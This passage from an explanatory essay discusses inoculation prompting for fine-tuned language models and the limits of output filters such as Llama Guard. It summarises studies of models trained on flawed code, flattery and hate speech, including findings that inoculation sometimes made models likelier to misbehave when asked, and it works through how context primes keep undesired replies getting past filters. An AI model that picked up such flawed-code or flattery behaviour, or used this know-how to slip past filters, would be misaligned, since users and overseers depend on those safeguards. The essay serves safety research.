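One objection to the usual account of inoculation is that part of the measured benefit is ordinary dependence on the training prompt. If a sentence appears in every training example and is then removed, the model may tie everything it learned to that sentence, whatever the sentence says. It would then show less of the unwanted behaviour simply because it shows less of everything it learned in training.

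That is not the whole explanation, because the meaning of the instruction also matters. In Wichers and colleagues' tests, irrelevant instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" worked much worse than ones that asked for the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that resembled a successful prompt but did not mention the flaw in the code, and it did not prevent misalignment.

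But if the objection is right, wanted behaviour should also suffer, and it often does. Tan and colleagues found that inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also reduced its use of capitals, though this did not happen with Qwen. Riché and colleagues list the loss of wanted traits among the method's known drawbacks. Dependence on the prompt therefore seems to explain part of the effect, and how much it explains probably differs a lot between cases.

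Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this dependence by making the training prompts more varied. They inoculated only the examples with mixed behaviour and paired the clean 5% with many different prompts that did not ask for the unwanted behaviour. They also repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of the training. On average over the six cases, the models kept more of the wanted behaviour than with standard inoculation and showed less of the unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts. Repetition alone did not explain the gains, which remained when standard inoculation repeated the same clean examples equally often. Flawed examples mistakenly sorted into the clean set increased the unwanted behaviour considerably, but clean examples sorted into the inoculated set did little harm.

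Riché and colleagues replaced the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted behaviour. They attached it during training, kept its weights fixed, and removed it afterwards. The simplest version left fewer and weaker triggers than a prompt did. It also worked for hate speech, which the model refused to write when prompted. But it preserved less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting, and the uncertainty in the averages was large.

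All these methods require the developer to know the unwanted behaviour in advance. Small changes in wording can also make a prompt much less effective, as happened in the flattery test when "Behave as if the above solution is correct" became "Respond as if". In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave when asked, so it is a poor choice for a product whose users might ask.

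### Checking the finished reply

An output filter is a separate program, often another language model, that checks a reply before the user sees it. Wang and colleagues mention one example, Llama Guard, which checks both requests and replies. A filter can catch a paraphrase that token blocking would miss. If it reads only the reply, the prime in the context can't influence it directly, but it also lacks the context that might show the user had a good reason to ask for the content.

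Suppose a filter catches 90% of undesired replies and wrongly stops one harmless reply in 1,000, and that the software samples a new reply whenever the filter stops one. Then

odds of undesired content after filtering = odds before × (0.1 ÷ 0.999)

The filter divides the odds of undesired content by about ten in every context. If 10 of every million replies would contain undesired content without the filter, about one does with it. In a context that raises the probability to 0.7, the filter lowers the odds from 2.3 to 0.23, and 19% of the replies that reach users still contain undesired content. Like ideal post-training, a filter with fixed error rates subtracts a constant from the log-odds and does not reduce the effect of the prime. Showing a standard apology instead of trying again would lower the share in that context to 7%, but most users in that context would get no answer.

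In ordinary use, the filter would block mostly harmless replies. Among a million first attempts, 10 of them undesired, it would stop 9 undesired replies and about 1,000 harmless ones. It would probably block the reply to the customer who wants the assistant to quote his own voicemail for a complaint. The filter also needs extra computation, and if it has to check the complete reply first, the service can't show the text as the model writes it.
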